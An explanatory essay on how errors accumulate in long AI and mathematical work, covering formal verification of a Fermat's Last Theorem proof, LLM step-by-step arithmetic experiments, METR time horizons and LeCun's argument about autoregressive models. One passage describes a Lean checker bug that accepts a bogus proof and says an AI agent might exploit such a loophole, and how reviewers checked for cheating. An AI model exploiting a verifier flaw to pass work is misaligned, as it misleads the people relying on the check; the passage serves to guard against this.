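A proper survey would formalise a random sample of papers, record every error, and note which theorems survive. It would also need to report any papers that could not be formalised, since these may contain the worst errors. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The Next Web estimates that the text the agents produced for the Fermat proof would have cost about $300,000 at list prices. In a smaller trial, Anthropic researchers spent three days and used three personal subscriptions to formalise a theorem about sums of three primes.

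### What a computer check leaves open

The finished Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. If people had written these with one mistaken statement or proof per thousand, there would be about 560 mistakes. In a computer check, however, the same small program examines every inference. All the inferences it accepts are valid unless the program has a flaw, in which case any of them could be wrong. Because the risk comes from this one shared cause, it need not grow with every added step, whereas the product model assumes that it does.

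In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug in the proof checker Lean would let it accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. Proofs by AI agents need particular care because an agent under pressure to finish might find and use such a loophole.

Anthropic ran two external checkers on its proof as well as Lean itself, so a bug in one program alone would not let an error through. Buzzard compiled the code and looked for cheating. He had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the hundred or so it found, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

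A checker also cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers, powers and addition. A comparison program confirmed that the statement matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof uses many complicated definitions, but even if one were wrong, such as the definition of a modular form, the theorem would still hold as long as Lean could derive it.

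The risk is greater when the theorem is about complicated objects. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had to define "polynomial laws", which generalise ordinary polynomials. The textbook definition refers to all number systems of a certain kind, but Lean's rules limit the formal definition to those up to a certain size. The formal definition also includes systems without subtraction, to fit Mathlib's conventions. They therefore had to work out why their version agrees with the textbook one in the cases that matter. If the two had differed there, Lean could still have accepted every later proof, but the theorems would have been about different objects.

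## What happens when language models carry out long sequences of simple steps?

Researchers can give a language model a task so simple that a program can check every step. They can then count every error, which nobody can do for the mathematical literature. By repeating the task many times, they can see exactly where errors occur and test whether the error rate stays the same from the first step to the last.

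### A running total

In Sinha and colleagues' task, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The model is given all the knowledge and the plan it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps.

The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to reply without showing any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per step, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step.

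The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the success rates for separate lookups and additions would therefore have greatly overestimated their accuracy on the combined task.

Taking a majority vote among several replies at each turn improved Gemma3-12B only slightly. Every reply came from the same long history, unlike in the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, so the replies probably shared many of their errors.

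### Length and earlier errors

Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the runs got longer. The growing amount of text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at later turns than at the first, so length alone reduced it. Planting more errors in the history lowered it further, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

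Larger models overcame only the first effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Only the effect of length changes the chance of a flawless run, because self-conditioning worsens only runs that already contain an error. The table compares three hypothetical models that all start with a 1% error rate.

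| Error rate after the first step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Accuracy at step 100, over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 99% |
| Rises by 0.02 percentage points per step | 13% | 97% |
| Jumps to 10% after the first error | 37% | 93% |

The third model looks the worst at step 100, but it is nearly three times as likely as the second to finish without an error. Average accuracy at each step doesn't show this difference, but testing the models with an error-free history does. In this task, that history looks just like one from a real flawless run because each reply is only a number.

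A rising error rate also changes how the chance of success falls with length. If the rate starts at e and rises by b with each step, the chance of n steps without an error is about

exp(−en − bn²/2).

Halving every error rate no longer doubles the horizon, because of the n² term. The second model in the table has a 50% chance of completing 47 steps. If both its starting error rate and its rate of increase were half as large, that number would rise to 78 rather than double to 94.

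*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models became less accurate as a written answer grew longer, even when the share of errors in it stayed fixed. Earlier errors also lowered later accuracy, and the overall correctness of the answer so far mattered about twice as much as the correctness of its last ten items.

### Why does one error lead to another?

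Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from how language models learn. Much of their training rewards them for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Agents that use software tools can repeat mistakes for a similar reason. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models by adding a failed command and its error message to the record. All six became more likely to write the same command again. On 19% of test items, the model's most likely reply was an exact copy of the failed command, compared with none before the failure. Most of this effect came from having the command in the text, regardless of the message that followed it.

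Models that think before replying did better. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards success at a task as well as likely text, or because the system deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers.

Simpler remedies were less effective:

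- Gemma3 models that wrote out their working, with that working kept in the history, still made more errors after planted ones.
- Telling models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled up its memory sooner. It barely helped Qwen3, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
- Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns helped it keep going for longer. This works here because the last total contains everything the next step needs from the past.

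*LEAD* (2026) found that giving the model each step in isolation improved the reliability of long runs more than trimming the text did.

Thinking also let models complete many more steps in a single reply. Without any working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six of the dictionary's numbers with 80% accuracy. The table gives the longest lists that thinking models could handle at that accuracy in 2025, with the error rate each implies under the product model.

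| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are effective error rates, since a model could correct a mistake in its reasoning before giving the final sum. They also apply only to this task. The much newer GPT-6 Astra made errors far more often in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains, which used very large numbers.

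### A ledger with 400 records

Different parts of the same step can have very different error rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 records one at a time, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the test 20 times on each of two computers.

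On the first computer, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rates for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. But the hazard rate for errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest.

Part of this increase came from harder questions, since duplicates that were 150 or 300 records apart could occur only late in a run. The model did not miss more of the duplicates that were 5 or 40 records apart, but it mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. A longer list of past codes may leave more room for confusion.

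To rule out self-conditioning, Serval also analyzed only the steps with no earlier error of any kind. The hazard rate still rose, from about 0.1% to 1.3%. Such a rise lowers the chance of a flawless run, but the figures are based on only eight errors, and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data.

The count was reliable only when nothing interrupted it. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers. Useful text could also disrupt the count. Adding a list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors by about three-quarters on the second computer, but the count again went wrong in every run.

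With the irrelevant text, 63% of the counts on that computer were wrong, although the chance of a first mistake was only 0.7% per step. After a mistake, the model mostly kept counting from the wrong number. Those later steps were probably correct given their inputs, like the additions that followed the mismeasured bedroom. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the later steps themselves become less accurate.

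Serval confirmed this by secretly adding 10 to one count in the model's history. All 20 runs continued from the false number. When a message gave the true count before every record, all 20 returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In a test with the irrelevant text, the model received one reminder in each of the 15 runs where the count had gone wrong. The count then stayed correct to the end in four runs and never recovered in five.

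Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer duplicate errors, but the 32-billion-parameter model's failures were unevenly spread across its runs. Five of its 20 runs had any kind of error within 25 steps, while six had none in all 400. If the error rate were constant and a quarter of runs had an error within 25 steps, only about 1% would be error-free after 400, rather than the observed 30%. Serval says this pattern still needs confirming because it was not statistically significant under the stricter of two corrections for running many tests.

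### Passing on results instead of the whole history

A system can also keep its history short by passing on only the results of earlier steps. Liu and colleagues tried this with 250 pairs of mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when they received nothing from the first, 57.2% when they received its answer, and 58.3% when they received the reasoning as well.

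The experiment doesn't show how an error would pass along a chain in which each step needs the one before, because the second problem did not depend on the first. The models had no need for the first answer, so the result doesn't establish that an answer is nearly as useful as the full reasoning behind it. The prompts also contained different instructions, which could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much repeated attempts help, using arithmetic in base 7. On one set of additions, a small model's success rate rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% within 32 attempts. A larger model's success rate on a set of multiplications rose from 14% to 84%. It would have reached about 99% if all the multiplications had been equally hard and the attempts independent. Repeated attempts help least on the problems a model is most likely to get wrong.

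### Conversations that take a wrong turn

People often give a chatbot their requirements a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They took instructions for tasks such as writing code, split them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving the full instruction at the start. They kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so the new wording was not the main problem. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a complete answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts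 more than doubled.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the list at once and 59.1% when the pieces came one by one. When the user restated everything at the end, it scored 76.6%. It then had all the information it needed, but the earlier conversation, including its own premature answers, still lowered its score by about 14 percentage points.

The product model does not describe this loss well. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two turns did about as much harm as splitting it across eight. If each turn added its own risk of error, eight turns would have been much worse. Most of the harm seems to come from the language models committing to an answer before they have all the information.

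Performance dropped about as much in the study's two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as in the others, even though thinking had kept Qwen3 from being affected by its earlier mistakes in the running-total task. Laban and colleagues found no comparable drop in translation, where a model can complete each new piece without revising the rest.

### Can a team of agents contain errors?

Several agents can check one another's work, but they also have to share information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving every arrangement the same total computing budget.

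Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time on average. Teams whose members worked separately, with a final step that joined their outputs without comparing them, averaged 37.0%. Teams with a coordinator averaged 46.3%, and teams whose members debated averaged 47.7%.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator limited this to 4.4-fold. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The average success rates imply that teams working separately failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and that teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. The amplification figures did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other features of the teams.

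The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate lines of research, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on earlier ones, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a coordinator and to 17.0% with separate agents. Some of this drop may have come from dividing the budget, which left each agent less room to reason, rather than from errors passing between agents.

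### From simple tasks to real work

Researchers can use simple tasks to test whether the error rate rises with task length and whether it depends on past mistakes. The results don't give the error rate for a real job, where the steps vary in difficulty, several plans may work and an agent can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks reliably.

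They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. Roughly 20% of failures on one set of general research questions resembled it, as did 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household chores. For example, an agent might search the same irrelevant pages repeatedly. These shares depend on judgement, because it is often unclear which step was wrong.

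In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery. But runs with one recovery may also involve more capable agents or tasks where errors are easier to fix, so the first recovery may not have caused the later ones.

Real tasks also have effects outside the model's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in a text record, with no environment for them to change. If an agent has saved a wrong price in a shop's database, deleting that step from its history leaves the price wrong and removes the agent's record of having saved it.

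*ChainWorld* (2026) comes closer to office work by joining separate computer tasks into longer chains. GPT-5.5, the best of the four models tested, completed at most 31% of the chains. The success rate was higher on individual tasks, so many failed chains still contained finished work, which the product model does not measure.

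## How does the success of AI agents fall with the length of the task?

Real work rarely comes in steps that a program can count, so the non-profit evaluator METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If each minute of human work acts like a step in the product model, an agent's success rate should fall exponentially as tasks get longer.

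### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times that professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity took in their successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically. The agent's working time doesn't count, and it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

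METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The agent's ability determines α, and β sets how fast success falls with length. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds were therefore 1 to 1 at about an hour and 4 to 1 at a quarter of an hour, so each doubling roughly halved them. The curve gives it a 33% chance on a two-hour task.

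Horizons have grown quickly since then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. Both Opus figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. By May, METR was warning that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

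METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task models can finish, doubles every 3.6 months.

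The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

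Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times Google's.

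### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If T₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

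p = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

This is the product model with minutes in place of steps, so an hour-long task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. Multiplication confirms this, since three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a 51% chance of all succeeding. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, the same ratios as for numbers of steps in the product model.

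Ord used these ratios to estimate how long agents would take to go from 50% success to higher reliability on tasks of a given length. Going from a seventieth of that length to the full length takes about six doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, agents would reach 99% success about four years after reaching 50%. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would take just under two years.

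### Comparing the prediction with the data

Ord thought the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was good, given the noise in the data. The 80% horizons of later agents fell further below the prediction. The GPT-5 figures in the table come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a METR researcher's reply to Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

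| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a half-life | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | about 97 minutes | 42 minutes |

METR calculates its 80% horizons from the fitted logistic curve rather than measuring them separately. Other ways of modelling the same data give very different values. Moss allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length and put the 80% horizon for the last agent in the table at about 5 minutes. A statistician working with METR made a similar allowance and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

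Ord noticed a larger discrepancy for people. The human testers succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives about 6% instead of 0.4%, because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when it should square it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the human results might combine testers of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

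### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes with task length t, since the rate is proportional to t^(κ−1). The rate is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's model, rises with length when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, doubling the length lowers the hazard rate by about 24%.

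Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every agent and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve is

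p = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ).

At κ = 0.6, the chance of success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon is 2^(−2^0.6), or about 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate. The agent is better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse at short ones. Its 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. After an agent reaches 50% success on tasks of a given length, its 50% horizon would have to double about ten more times for it to reach 99%, instead of about six times under a constant hazard rate.

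Because κ is lower for people, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones. With κ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull curve gives 22% success at 12 hours, close to what Ord read from the human results.

Hamilton put κ for the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord described the agents' values as clustered around 0.6. As a rough check, the Weibull curves that match the horizons in the table above have a κ of 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. These values fit Hamilton's range better than a tight cluster at 0.6, although they depend on the assumptions of METR's logistic curve. The difference matters at high reliability, because at κ = 0.9 the 99% horizon is about 1/110 of the 50% horizon, ten times as long as at κ = 0.6.

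Hamilton found no link between κ and the size of a model. Newer agents improved mainly through changes in λ, which lengthen the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. This agrees with METR's original finding that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

### Two curves that part at high reliability

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit the data better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. The table compares both curves with a constant hazard rate for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The logistic curve here is as steep as the Weibull curve at the ten-hour mark.

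| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success at 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

The last two columns nearly agree at 20 hours but differ almost fivefold at the 99% horizon. Ord reports a larger gap in the curves fitted to real agents, where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. He finds the Weibull slightly more plausible but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

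METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the ten-hour agent attempted a thousand different one-minute tasks, the constant hazard rate would predict about one failure, the logistic curve five and the Weibull fifteen. If faulty scoring caused failures on ten of the tasks, those alone would outnumber the five that the logistic curve predicts.

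### Does an agent become safer as it works?

METR's data show how often an agent completes one set of one-hour tasks and a different set of two-hour tasks. They do not follow runs through time. All of these curves represent the difference in success rates as if it were risk added during the second hour. A falling hazard rate therefore does not show that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

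The tasks also differ in difficulty, and as with the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, averaging over them can make a constant hazard rate appear to fall. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within every task but varies between tasks, with many low rates and a few high ones. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/T, the average success rate at length t is

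p = 1/(1 + t/T).

This is exactly METR's logistic curve for an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. With T set to 59 minutes, the curve matches both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published horizons to the nearest minute. Every Weibull curve with κ below 1 is also an average of exponential curves with different rates, so a κ below 1 does not rule out a constant hazard rate within each task.

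Repeated runs give direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. The kind of curve METR uses predicts about 60% if length alone determines the chance of success.

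Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour should succeed on 6% of four-hour tasks. But if half the tasks recorded as four hours really take a third as long and the other half take three times as long, it will succeed on 20% of them. For tasks recorded as 15 minutes, the same errors lower its success rate from 84% to 77%. The agent then looks better on long tasks and worse on short ones, as it would with a κ below 1.

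Errors of this size are plausible. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on estimates. In the discussion of Moss's post, a statistician working with METR recalled that only about 60% of a sample of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

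The choice of tasks can also affect the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI models. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of half-hour ones. The similar difficulty probably reflects which tasks METR collected, since there is no obvious reason why agents would not make more mistakes on the longer tasks in that range.

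### What would separate the explanations?

Researchers could run an agent many times on the same task and record when each run goes irreparably wrong. Repeating this for many tasks would give a hazard rate for each stage of each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks could no longer make the rate appear to fall. Dating the failures would be hard, because an agent may choose a bad design in the first ten minutes and fail a test only at the end. Someone would have to examine the intermediate work, as researchers have done step by step for much simpler tasks.

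Even within one task, the hazard rate could fall because some runs begin with a better plan than others. The runs with bad plans would fail early, leaving mostly those with good ones. To test this, researchers could give new agents a correct, half-finished version of the task and compare them with agents that had correctly completed the first half themselves. If the second group did better on the remaining work, something from the first half, such as a sound plan or knowledge of the problem, would be helping them.

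Another approach is to build the same task in several lengths, say one, two, four and eight hours, where each hour's work is about equally difficult and depends on the hour before. Joining separate problems would not make a longer task, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the hazard rate were constant, the success rate on each version of a given task would be the square of the rate on the version half as long. An agent that completed the one-hour version 90% of the time would complete the eight-hour version 43% of the time. If its hazard rate instead fell over the course of the task, with κ at 0.6, the figure would be 69%.

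## Must text generated one token at a time go wrong exponentially fast?

Everything an AI agent does comes from a language model that produces one token at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. If every token carried the same small risk of ruining the result, the chance of success would fall exponentially with the length of the text. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against autoregressive generation as a whole.

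### LeCun's argument

In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed". One slide shows all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 700-token answer has an even chance of being correct, and a 7,000-token answer has about a 1 in 1,100 chance.

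In a series of Twitter posts, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun acknowledged that training can make e smaller but wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem. He wrote that a solution would need models that are just as fluent but not autoregressive. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained why training is not enough. People tend to ask similar questions, so extra training might cover about 80% of them. The rest form a very long tail of prompts unlike anything in training, and he expected models to respond to those with nonsense.

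The 2023 slide left out the assumption that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the interview. By September 2025, he had added the assumption to the slide but had not changed the conclusion (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models", which he defines as systems that predict the next state of the world after an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). In July he still considered large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), but reports of his 2026 talks give a different main objection. In 雷峰网's summary of a September talk (*Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, in Chinese), his view is that language and tokens alone will never get AI past the barrier of the physical world. That objection could be right even if errors in text never compounded. In an earlier debate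 covered by The Decoder, LeCun accepted that predicting tokens works for language, because a dictionary is finite, but said it fails for continuous data such as video.

### Independence is not the crux

Many critics attack the independence assumption. MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, calls it the wrong turn in LeCun's argument. But the argument can do without it. Let eₜ be the chance that token t takes the answer outside the correct set, given that no earlier token has. By the chain rule, the chance of staying inside for n tokens is

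(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ).

If every eₜ is at least e, this product is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, however the errors depend on one another. So rather than independence, the argument has to assume that leaving the correct set is permanent and that the risk per token never falls below some fixed level.

The second premise is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the risk of a bad token is never zero. The weaker claim is true because language models give every token in their vocabulary some probability. But the risk can keep shrinking as the text gets longer without ever reaching zero. If it were 1% at the first token and fell in inverse proportion to the square of the token's position, the risks would add up to less than 1.7% over a text of any length. If it fell in inverse proportion to the position itself, a million-token text would still be correct about 87% of the time.

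LeCun's own account of training also implies that the per-token error rate, e, varies between questions. Suppose it is 0.001% on the 80% of questions that training covers and 1% on the rest. The average is about 0.2%, and at that rate a 1,000-token answer would be correct 13% of the time. But in this example 79% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, because nearly all the answers to familiar questions would be right and nearly all the others wrong. This supports his worry about unfamiliar prompts, but it also means that the share of correct answers can't be predicted from the average error rate and the answer length alone.

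### What does it mean to leave the correct answers?

The picture of a small tree of acceptable sequences inside a huge tree of possible ones can mislead, because it shows how many sequences are wrong but not how likely the model is to produce them. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and 50 of them would be acceptable at each point. Only one in 10³⁰ of all ten-token sequences is acceptable. But if the model gives the acceptable tokens a combined probability of 99.99% at each point, it produces an acceptable sequence 99.9% of the time.

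Most questions also have many correct answers. A model can say that Canberra is the capital of Australia in thousands of ways, and a different word order is not an error. Only a few tokens, such as the first one of the city's name, determine whether the answer is right.

A model may write that Australia's capital is Sydney, then notice the mistake and correct it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Models that reason in writing do revise wrong answers, so the chance that the current answer is wrong can go down as well as up. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites Gwern's point as evidence against LeCun's formula.

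LeCun's defenders could reply that a text that corrects its own error never left the set of correct answers. An answer would then leave the set only when nothing the model could write next would fix it. Leaving is permanent by that definition, but it almost never happens, because a model can nearly always add a correction. Errors usually become permanent because the model stops writing or someone acts on the text before the correction comes. The error rate that matters is therefore the rate of mistakes the model will not repair, which counting wrong tokens does not measure.

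Miranda, who accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are really unrecoverable, offers no data on this rate.

### The two-rate model

Arbuzov and colleagues turn the idea of a few decisive tokens into a formula. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine. With separate error rates for the two groups,

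P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They expect e_non to approach zero as context builds up, so that only the key tokens matter. How accuracy falls with length then depends on how k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of the length. If k grows with the square root of n, accuracy falls as a "stretched" exponential, which is slower than an ordinary one. If k stops growing, accuracy stops falling.

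The table compares these cases with one where k is a fixed share of the text. In every case, 90 of the first 1,000 tokens are key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong.

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share (9%) | 40% | 0.01% | less than 1 in 10³⁹ |
| Square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
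| Logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| No growth after 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Having two error rates changes very little by itself. If key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the result is an ordinary product model with a lower average error rate. All the improvement comes from assuming that this share shrinks as texts get longer.

The evidence for that assumption is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a study that classed about 9% of tokens in natural text as dependent on distant context. Elsewhere they call this share "small and stable", but a stable share would make k grow in proportion to n. They also suggest that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. This may be true of an essay that develops a single idea, but it is hard to believe of a long computer program, where each new function requires new decisions.

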